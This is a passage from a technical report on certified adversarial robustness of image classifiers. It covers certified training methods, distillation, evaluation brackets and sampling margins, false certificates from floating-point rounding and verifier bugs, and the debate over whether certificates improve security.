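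The training loss uses a weighted average of the two margin bounds,

(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the resulting loss is still an upper bound on the worst case. The weight on the tighter bound, β, usually falls from 1 to 0 during training, so that only the IBP bound is used at the end, but Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

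The table gives their errors for the largest network, using the setting of κ with the lowest certified error in each case.

| Data and ε | Training | Clean error | Attack error (PGD) | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 2.12% | 6.78% | 8.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 1.82% | 6.05% | 7.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 39.22% | 50.40% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.48% | 40.28% | 46.03% |
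| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 58.43% | 68.73% | 70.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 54.02% | 65.42% | 66.94% |

The lower and upper bounds are close together. In the last row, the adversarial error on the test set must be between 65.42% and 66.94%. But the network misclassifies more than half of the clean images. Putting more weight on clean images, with κ falling from 1 to 0.5, reduces the clean error to 45.47% but raises the certified error to 69.55%.

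### Why looser bounds often train better

Networks trained with plain intervals often have lower certified errors than networks trained with tighter linear relaxations, especially at large ε, even though a tighter bound should distort training less and so give better networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two properties besides tightness, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation trains badly if its bound jumps when the weights change slightly, or if the bound is so sensitive to small changes that the loss surface has many local minima.

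CROWN's rule for choosing lower lines can make its bound jump. For a neuron whose input z ranges from −1 to u and whose weight in the margin is positive, CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 if u is at most 1, and h ≥ z if u is above 1. When a weight update moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound on the neuron's output drops from 0 to −1. The gradient used for the update doesn't reflect this drop, because it is computed on only one side of the jump. The interval's lower end is 0 in both cases, and in general the ends of an interval move continuously with the weights.

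The same neuron shows that CROWN is not always tighter than IBP, because the line h ≥ z allows a ReLU to have a negative output. CROWN is better on most networks, but it can do much worse on those trained with IBP, because they adapt to the IBP bound. For one such MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Zhang and colleagues measured a certified error of 10.68% with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN.

Fixing a relaxation by hand is difficult because, as *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports, changes that improve one of the three properties often make another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss surface by replacing the loss at the current weights with an average over random Gaussian changes to them. For the neuron above, the sudden drop from 0 to −1 becomes a gradual slope that gradient descent can follow, while the underlying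 bound stays tight. Estimating the average takes extra computation, since each update needs the bound at several sets of weights.

The paradox also has exceptions. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared four certified training methods by their errors under AutoAttack in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. Wong and Kolter's dual bound, the tightest of the four relaxations, gave the best results for Euclidean perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for max-norm perturbations on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A small perturbation set leaves few neurons unstable, so the tight relaxation is nearly exact and probably jumps less often.

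### Losses between the bounds

An attack's loss is usually too low and the IBP loss too high, so a loss between them might be closer to the true worst case. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box around an attack's result:

1. Run PGD to find a point with a high loss.
2. Choose a box of radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1, and centre it on that point.
3. Move the centre just far enough for the whole box to fit inside the perturbation set.
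4. Pass the box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting margin bounds.

As λ approaches 0, the method becomes adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it is IBP training. On the example network with ε = 1 and λ = 0.1, suppose PGD finds the error at x = −1. The box then runs from −1 to −0.8. IBP gives a margin of −0.6 over this box, compared with −1.5 over the whole perturbation set and a true minimum of −0.5.

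Shrinking the box by some factor reduces the looseness by a larger factor. Müller and colleagues prove that if a ReLU's input intervals are more often centred below zero than above it, the average output radius grows faster than the input radius. Larger boxes make more inactive neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds width to the output. Trained networks have more inactive neurons than active ones, and the effect builds up over the layers.

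MTL-IBP mixes the losses directly. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines it as

(1 − α) × (attack loss) + α × (IBP loss).

A related loss, CC-IBP, mixes the margins and then computes cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy is convex in the scores, CC-IBP is never larger than MTL-IBP for the same α. On the example network with ε = 0.7, the attack loss is 0.42 and the IBP loss is 0.77, so MTL-IBP equals the true worst-case loss of 0.46 when α is about 0.1. For a real network, nobody knows which α gives the true worst-case loss, and it would differ between inputs, so researchers choose α by trying several values.

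SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are "expressive" losses, meaning that one parameter raises the loss continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. This lets a trainer use just enough of the IBP loss to make verification possible.

### Why the training loss need not be a valid bound

A loss between the bounds can be lower than the true worst case. If PGD ends at x = 1 on the example network, SABR's box runs from 0.8 to 1 and gives a margin of 0.5. But the network misclassifies x = −1, so a certificate based on that margin would be false.

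The training loss need not be an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because a verifier later certifies the finished network over the whole perturbation set. The verifier's proof depends only on the final weights, so a complete verifier would find the error at x = −1 whatever the training loss had been. Without an upper bound, however, a low training loss no longer guarantees a limit on the adversarial error on the training inputs.

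The final verifier also has to be stronger than the one used in training. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of λ and verified each with IBP, DeepPoly and a complete branch-and-bound verifier. At λ = 1 the three gave similar certified accuracies. As λ fell, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose. The share of images IBP could certify dropped quickly, while the share the complete verifier could certify rose at first and fell only when λ became too small. Networks can therefore be provably robust without the strong regularisation of IBP training, but branch and bound is needed to prove their robustness.

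### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks are usually more accurate than certified ones on both clean and attacked images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) therefore uses them as teachers for certified networks, a technique called distillation. The method, CC-Dist, first trains the teacher, a seven-layer convolutional network, with ten-step PGD. It then trains a student of the same design with the CC-IBP loss and a second term that keeps the student's features (the activations that feed the last layer) close to the teacher's.

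The second term compares each of the teacher's features on the unaltered image with a range of values for the corresponding student feature. The ends of the range are weighted averages of the student's feature at the attack point and its IBP bounds, using the same α as the CC-IBP loss. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the range, summed over all features. Minimizing this penalty trains the student to imitate the teacher throughout the perturbation set, not just at one point.

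The table compares one student with its teacher on each dataset. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 contain downscaled ImageNet photographs. The verified accuracies come from running branch and bound on the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image, while the other accuracies come from the full test sets.

| Data and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy, 500 images |
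|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
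| ImageNet64, 1/255 | student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.55 percentage points lower than the teacher's, but its certified accuracy is 63 points higher. The teacher's adversarial error is between about 27% and almost 99%, while the student's is between about 29% and 36%. At ε = 8/255, the student's bounds are only about a point apart, but its clean accuracy is 23 points lower than the teacher's.

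These brackets are approximate because the two bounds come from different sets of images. That is also why the TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy appears higher than its AutoAttack accuracy, which is impossible on the same images. The 500 images can also be unrepresentative. On ImageNet64, the student's certified accuracy was 5.6% on those images, while this method averaged 14.12% over the full test set, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

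To measure the effect of the teacher, De Palma trained six networks with distillation and six without. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Both gains exceeded the variation between runs. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but certified accuracy hardly changed, rising from 34.89% to 35.05%. Adding distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP clearly improved clean accuracy at 2/255 but brought no significant gains at 8/255. Teachers trained only on clean images gave worse results.

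A second distillation method, AD-CERT, compares predictions instead of features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* trains the student's class probabilities at the attack point to match the teacher's on the clean image, and adds a weighted IBP loss. The student must be trained on attacked images for this to work. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions for clean images, without an IBP loss, had an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.52% at ε = 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.48%.

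The table below shows progress in certified training on CIFAR-10. The first three rows are from Müller and colleagues, the next two are De Palma's averages, and the last two are from the AD-CERT paper. SortNet is a Lipschitz network designed for the max norm, not a ReLU network.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
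| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| CC-IBP | 79.83% | 63.51% | 54.13% | 34.89% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

AD-CERT certifies slightly more images than CC-Dist at both values of ε but is less accurate on clean images. When its developers ran both methods with the same teacher and settings at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy grew to 5.4 points (65.20% against 59.80%). However, they had chosen those settings for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist did much better in De Palma's own experiments, so most of this lead probably comes from the teacher and the settings.

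### Comparing whole trade-off curves

It is hard to judge a method from a single pair of accuracies when its settings can trade one accuracy for the other. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead compares methods by their Pareto fronts. A method's front is the set of results for which no other setting raises one accuracy without lowering the other.

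The same automatic search tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. It covered κ, β, λ, α, the ε schedule and general settings such as the learning rate. Fast incomplete verifiers guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then verified the best networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Nearly all the published results fell below the new curves. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, better settings raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost six percentage points over the best earlier results. Later researchers had stopped changing κ gradually when training with IBP and CROWN-IBP, but the gradual change was important for both methods. Part of the apparent progress since then came from comparing well-tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

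The newer methods are still better at small ε. At 2/255, SABR gave the highest clean accuracies, and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved on earlier results by about two points on both measures. But at ε = 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed little, and IBP and CROWN-IBP were the best choices when clean accuracy mattered most. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training based on IBP has made little progress at this radius since it began. The table above supports this for certified accuracy, which rises by less than a point from IBP to AD-CERT at 8/255. Clean accuracy rises by almost five points, but in the search, the four methods differed much less in clean accuracy than earlier results had suggested.

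Many published scores are also too high because researchers chose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for validation. Every curve from the repeated search was worse than the corresponding one tuned on the test set, though part of the difference may come from having fewer images to train on. Tuning on the test set distorts the estimate of how many new images the verifier could certify, but certificates for individual test images remain valid.

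Their results also suggest that very long verification runs add little to such comparisons. On CIFAR-10, lowering the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 gave the same fronts and, for SABR at ε = 2/255, cut the total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227.

### Does certified training make networks less robust?

Certified training can produce a network that is provably robust on many inputs, but adversarial training might have produced one with a lower adversarial error, even if no verifier can prove it. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found evidence of this in most of their comparisons. Certified training gave an AutoAttack error up to 15 percentage points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 points higher on TinyImageNet. Its clean error was up to 25 and 35 points higher, respectively. The exception was MNIST in the max norm, where the best certified method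 had a lower AutoAttack error than adversarial training.

Gowal and colleagues had found a similar gap on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, the PGD error was 90.88% after IBP training and 70.03% after adversarial training. The IBP-trained network's certified error was 93.87%, lower than the 99.9% error from always guessing the same class, but it misclassified 84.04% of the images without any attack.

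AutoAttack and PGD errors are only lower bounds, so they cannot prove that the adversarially trained networks are more robust. On ImageNet, the IBP network's true error is between 90.88% and 93.87%. The adversarially trained network has no useful certified upper bound, so its true error could be anywhere above 70.03%. That error would have to be more than 20 percentage points above the attack error to match the IBP network's, which seems unlikely for a standard adversarially trained network.

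De Bartolomeis and colleagues also tested an adversary restricted to a few randomly chosen perpendicular directions, searching for errors along each line. With so few possible changes, the search should miss almost nothing, so the measured error is essentially the true one. Compared with adversarial training, certified training raised this error by up to 45 points on artificial data with two classes on concentric spheres, and by up to 5 points on CIFAR-10. These are the strongest results in favour of the claim, but they cover only an unusually weak adversary and Wong and Kolter's dual bound.

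The gap grew when ε was larger, when the classes were closer together, and when the allowed directions included one that led more directly to the other class. The researchers suggest that all three changes increase the number of unstable neurons. Relaxations are loose on unstable neurons, so training has to suppress them, including some that the network needs for accurate classification.

Their experiments did not include SABR or later methods, which regularise less. The gap is smaller for De Palma's student networks, whose AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 2.55 points below their teachers' at ε = 2/255 and 4.82 points below at 8/255. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the AD-CERT student had a higher AutoAttack accuracy than its teacher, 94.64% against 93.83%. The loss of robustness therefore depends on the training method and the data, and making a network verifiable does not always cause it.

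### A limit set by the data

Some errors may be unavoidable for any classifier. If the same image could show either a cat or a dog, even the best classifier will sometimes be wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a given distribution:

expected value of 1 − (probability of the most likely class, given x).

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) extends this idea to robustness. A classifier that is right throughout an input's perturbation set is also right at a random point of that set. A classifier's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed its accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs, which is at most one minus the Bayes error of those inputs. Random perturbation makes the classes overlap more, so this Bayes error is usually higher than that of the original inputs.

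Inputs near a class boundary tighten the limit. Suppose one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, with both equally common. The Bayes error is zero, and random perturbation with ε = 0.1 raises it to 2.5%. But no classifier can be robust on more than 90% of the inputs, because inputs within 0.1 of the boundary can be perturbed into the other class.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun estimate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. They compare this with SABR's 62.84% at ε = 2/255, the best result in 2023. AD-CERT has since reached 65.08%, so if the estimate is right, about 2.4 points of improvement remain possible.

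The estimate of 67.49% at ε = 2/255 is doubtful. A limit that comes from the data applies to every classifier's robust accuracy, whether or not a verifier can prove that accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows. Yet the leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under the best known attacks at ε = 8/255, four times the radius. Either those attacks miss errors on more than 6% of inputs or the estimate is too low. The second seems more likely, because a change of 2/255 rarely makes a photograph's true class uncertain, and the calculation requires estimating how the classes overlap in a space with 3,072 coordinates. The principle that the data can limit robust accuracy is sound, but 67.49% is not a proven limit for CIFAR-10.

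## Reporting the two bounds and finding faults in them

Accuracy under attack counts every undecided input as robust, while certified accuracy counts them all as errors. An evaluator can avoid both assumptions by sorting the test set into the following groups and reporting the number of inputs in each.

1. Run the classifier on every unaltered input. A mistake already counts as an adversarial error.
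2. Attack the remaining inputs, after checking the attack as described earlier. Save each successful point, reload it, measure its distance from the original and run the classifier on it again.
3. Run the verifier on the inputs that survive. Count an input as robust if the verifier proves it, and as an error if the verifier finds a misclassified point that passes the check in step 2. Count timeouts and crashes as undecided.
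4. Run the verifier on some inputs for which the attack succeeded, with the verifier's own attack switched off. It should prove none of them robust, so even one proof reveals a fault.

Take an invented case with 10,000 test images, of which 7,060 survive the attack and 6,440 are certified. The report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | max norm, ε = 2/255, pixel values kept between 0 and 1 |
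| Classifier | exported file with its preprocessing, 32-bit arithmetic |
| Inputs | all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Attack | AutoAttack, standard settings |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, with version, hardware and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image |
| Misclassified | 2,940 |
| Proved robust | 6,440 |
| Undecided | 620 |

The attack error is 29.4%. Adding the 620 undecided images gives a certified error of 35.6%.

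The undecided count can change a comparison between classifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, with the same time limit and number of images as above. The verifier certified 66.04% of images for the standard network and 60.28% for a wider one, and timed out on 6.58% and 14.33% respectively. If it found an error on all the remaining images, the brackets are 27.4% to 34.0% for the standard network and 25.4% to 39.7% for the wider one. These overlap, so either network could have the lower adversarial error, even though the verifier certified more images for the standard one. The timeouts alone took about 183 hours of computation for the standard network and 398 for the wider one.

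### From the test set to new inputs

The bracket describes these 10,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality extends it to new images from the same source. If the n test images are independent random draws, the probability that the adversarial error on the test set differs from the error on the whole distribution by t or more is at most

2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or 1.36 percentage points. The test-set error is between 29.4% and 35.6%, so with 95% confidence the error on the whole distribution is between 28.0% and 37.0%. The 95% applies to both bounds together. Certificates from randomised smoothing would add a small chance of failure.

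Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any error rate. A binomial calculation would give a margin of about 0.9 points here.

Verification is slow, so researchers often run the verifier on only a subset of the test images. Suppose the evaluator attacks all 10,000 images but runs the verifier on a random 500 and certifies 322 of them, again 64.4%. With a 2.5% chance of failure allowed at each end, the margin for the upper bound grows to √(ln 40 / 1,000), or 6.1 points, and the range for the error on the whole distribution becomes 28.0% to 41.7%. For the 10,000 test images, the 322 proofs guarantee only that the error is at most 96.8%.

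The calculation also assumes that the choice of classifier did not depend on the test images. If a researcher trains 300 classifiers and reports the one that does best on the test set, part of its lead may be luck. Making the inequality hold for all 300 at once raises the margin from 1.36 to 2.17 points. The wider margin is still not enough if each test result influenced which classifier the researcher trained next. The remedy is to tune on separate images, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did when they repeated their search.

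Tuning the attack or the verifier on the test images is harmless, because neither changes the classifier's adversarial error on those images.

### False certificates from rounding

Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Rounding in the network can make a tiny positive margin negative, and rounding in the verifier can make a negative bound positive.

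Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false certificates from the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for a misclassified point within ε of the dimmed image. They tried 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five implementations of the same network operations, and found one in 82 of 320 cases.

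Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, left the MNIST images unaltered and chose the radius instead. They found an adversarial example for an image, then ran the verifier with the radius set to exactly the distance between the two. A predecessor of α,β-CROWN wrongly certified 2.6% of the images on a very small network, and a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 15.8% on an ordinary one. These rates may be too high because the researchers also measured the distances with rounding, so some of the adversarial examples may be slightly outside the radius. When they used a rigorous upper limit on the distance for linear classifiers, the attack's highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%.

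Both experiments used deliberately chosen borderline cases. Murray instead tested ordinary images at radii fixed in advance, which is how researchers measure certified error. His search found no false certificates on three normally trained networks. He then altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled inside the network, which magnified the rounding errors about a million times but left the certificates almost unchanged. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The search then refuted 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 7.9% on CIFAR-10.

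Rounding is therefore unlikely to change a figure such as 35.6% much if the evaluators trained the network themselves. It matters more when the network comes from a supplier who could gain from a false certificate.

Certifying a slightly smaller radius than the verifier reports does not reliably fix the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that had adversarial examples even within a radius 0.1 smaller than the certified one. Their remedy is interval arithmetic that rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. When they computed certified radii this way, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

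Murray extends this protection to Lipschitz certificates for networks. The usual test requires the margin to exceed Lε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. A network that rounds has no finite L, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. His method keeps the L of the exact network and adds a term D, which limits how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the perturbation set:

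margin > Lε + D.

The table gives the share of test images that each method certified and the network classified correctly. DeepPoly used smaller perturbation sets, so its figures are comparable only with each other.

| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
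| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The 32-bit figures for Murray's method use measurements from a more precise run of the network to reduce D. Without them, the CIFAR-10 figure is 16.96%. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost any certificates. Murray's method takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, but its program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the program. α,β-CROWN, Marabou and most other leading verifiers still assume exact arithmetic.

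### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error. If two verifiers disagree about an input, the one that reports a misclassification must supply a point that the network supposedly misclassifies. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes how to settle the disagreement by running the network on that point. If the network does misclassify it, the other verifier's proof is false; otherwise, the fault is in the verifier that supplied the point.

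This test does not help when every verifier reports a proof or a timeout. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark on which no tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 errors that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find. Any proof that a network is robust in a region containing one of these errors must be false.

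α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two leading verifiers, both "proved" all nine such inputs robust on one network with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both relied on the same library, which wrongly assumed that the averaging windows never overlap. Agreement between verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of 20 inputs on vision transformers. No verifier gave a false proof on the plain convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks, which make up most of the networks in this report.

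The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark. Entrants lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues also tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier competitions had accepted points slightly outside the perturbation set, so a proof and a counterexample for the same input could both count as correct. Now the point must lie inside the set, with no tolerance, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment.

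An evaluator should also check what "proved" means in a tool's output. One 2026 entrant, SobolBox, can report a proof based on sampled outputs. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they should not be included in a certified error. Tests with known answers are increasingly useful because new verifiers are becoming quicker to write. The runner-up, vibecheck, took two months to build, with an AI coding assistant writing the code.

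### The verified model and the deployed one

A valid proof for one program may not hold for another that uses the same weights, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different rounded sum. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, the implementation with the largest rounding errors had false certificates in 32 of 64 cases, while another had them in 8.

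*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed how large the difference can be if someone plants it deliberately. The researchers modified an MNIST network so that its behaviour depended on rounding. On the same graphics processor, one version had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. Ten verifier configurations, tested on several such networks, all missed the change that depended on numerical precision and the hardest one that depended on the order of addition, although the change that depended on order never took effect in the eight environments tried.

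Rounding intervals outwards does not fully solve this problem. Szász and colleagues prove that such intervals always contain the exact result, but may not contain the result of a program that adds in an unknown order. A valid proof for the deployed network needs a fixed order of addition and a fixed precision, and the verifier must use both.

Evaluators should verify the exported file that will be deployed, including its preprocessing, and record the hardware, libraries, precision and batch size. They should then rerun the test images and the saved attack points on the deployed system. They could also use a quantised network, which restricts weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the differences between implementations.

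### What a correct certificate leaves out

A correct certificate covers only one input, one network and one perturbation set. It does not cover a larger ε, and it may cover very little in another norm, as with the Euclidean and max-norm certificates compared earlier. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it can change a pixel value at a sharp edge by almost the full range, so the shifted image can fall outside the certified set.

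The certified error on a test set estimates how often the classifier will fail to be provably robust on new inputs of the same kind. It doesn't apply to photographs from a different camera or with a different mix of subjects. It also doesn't cover other attacks on the system, such as tampering with the training data, stealing the model or bypassing the classifier.

### Do certificates improve security?

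Cullen and colleagues argue, in the words of their title, that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. They think current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

Their main argument is that a certificate cannot show whether someone has already altered an input, because a wrong prediction can have a certificate too.

A certificate can still show that an alteration did not change the prediction. If the adversary can move an image by at most ε and the altered image has a certified radius of at least ε, the original image must get the same prediction, for the same reason that Counter-Attack works. If that prediction is wrong, the classifier would also have been wrong without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant in this case. This protection depends on knowing the adversary's limit, which is often hard outside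 a benchmark.

They also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend giving them only to trusted users. Certificates can speed up attacks on inputs that have adversarial examples, but they don't create new adversarial examples. An attacker with full access to the model can often compute the certificates anyway.

Their third concern is that people who hear "guaranteed" may neglect other protections. They support this partly by analogy with differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, where a formal guarantee can be used as advertising. They accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but think the false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit.

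The strongest argument for certificates is that defences supported only by attack results have a poor record. Researchers broke seven of the nine such defences at ICLR 2018. A valid proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certificates can fail because of rounding, bugs or changes in deployment, but evaluators can test for all of these.

The concern about false security is mainly a reason to describe certificates precisely. "Proved robust on 64.4% of test images to max-norm changes of up to 2/255" is much harder to misread than "certified robust", and it shows how small the certified changes are. At that radius, each colour value can change by at most two of its 256 levels, so many changes that people would not notice fall outside the certificate.

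### Which bound to use for which decision

The attack error can show that a classifier is not robust enough, and the certified error can show that it is robust enough. The examples use the ranges from the invented case.

| Decision | Figure to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a classifier | attack error minus the sampling margin | Reject if the highest acceptable error is 25%, because the true error is at least 28.0% |
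| Accept a classifier | certified error plus the sampling margin | Accept if the limit is 40%, because the true error is at most 37.0% |
| Decide when the limit is inside the range | neither bound is enough | With a limit of 33%, try to settle the 620 undecided images |
| Choose between two classifiers on the same test set | certified error of one, attack error of the other | A rival is more robust on these images if its certified error is below 29.4% |
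| Spend on verification or on more test images | width of the bracket and the sampling margin | Choose verification, because the bracket is 6.2 points wide and the margin is 1.36 |
| Rely on one prediction | the certificate for that input | The 64.4% average does not show whether this input is robust |
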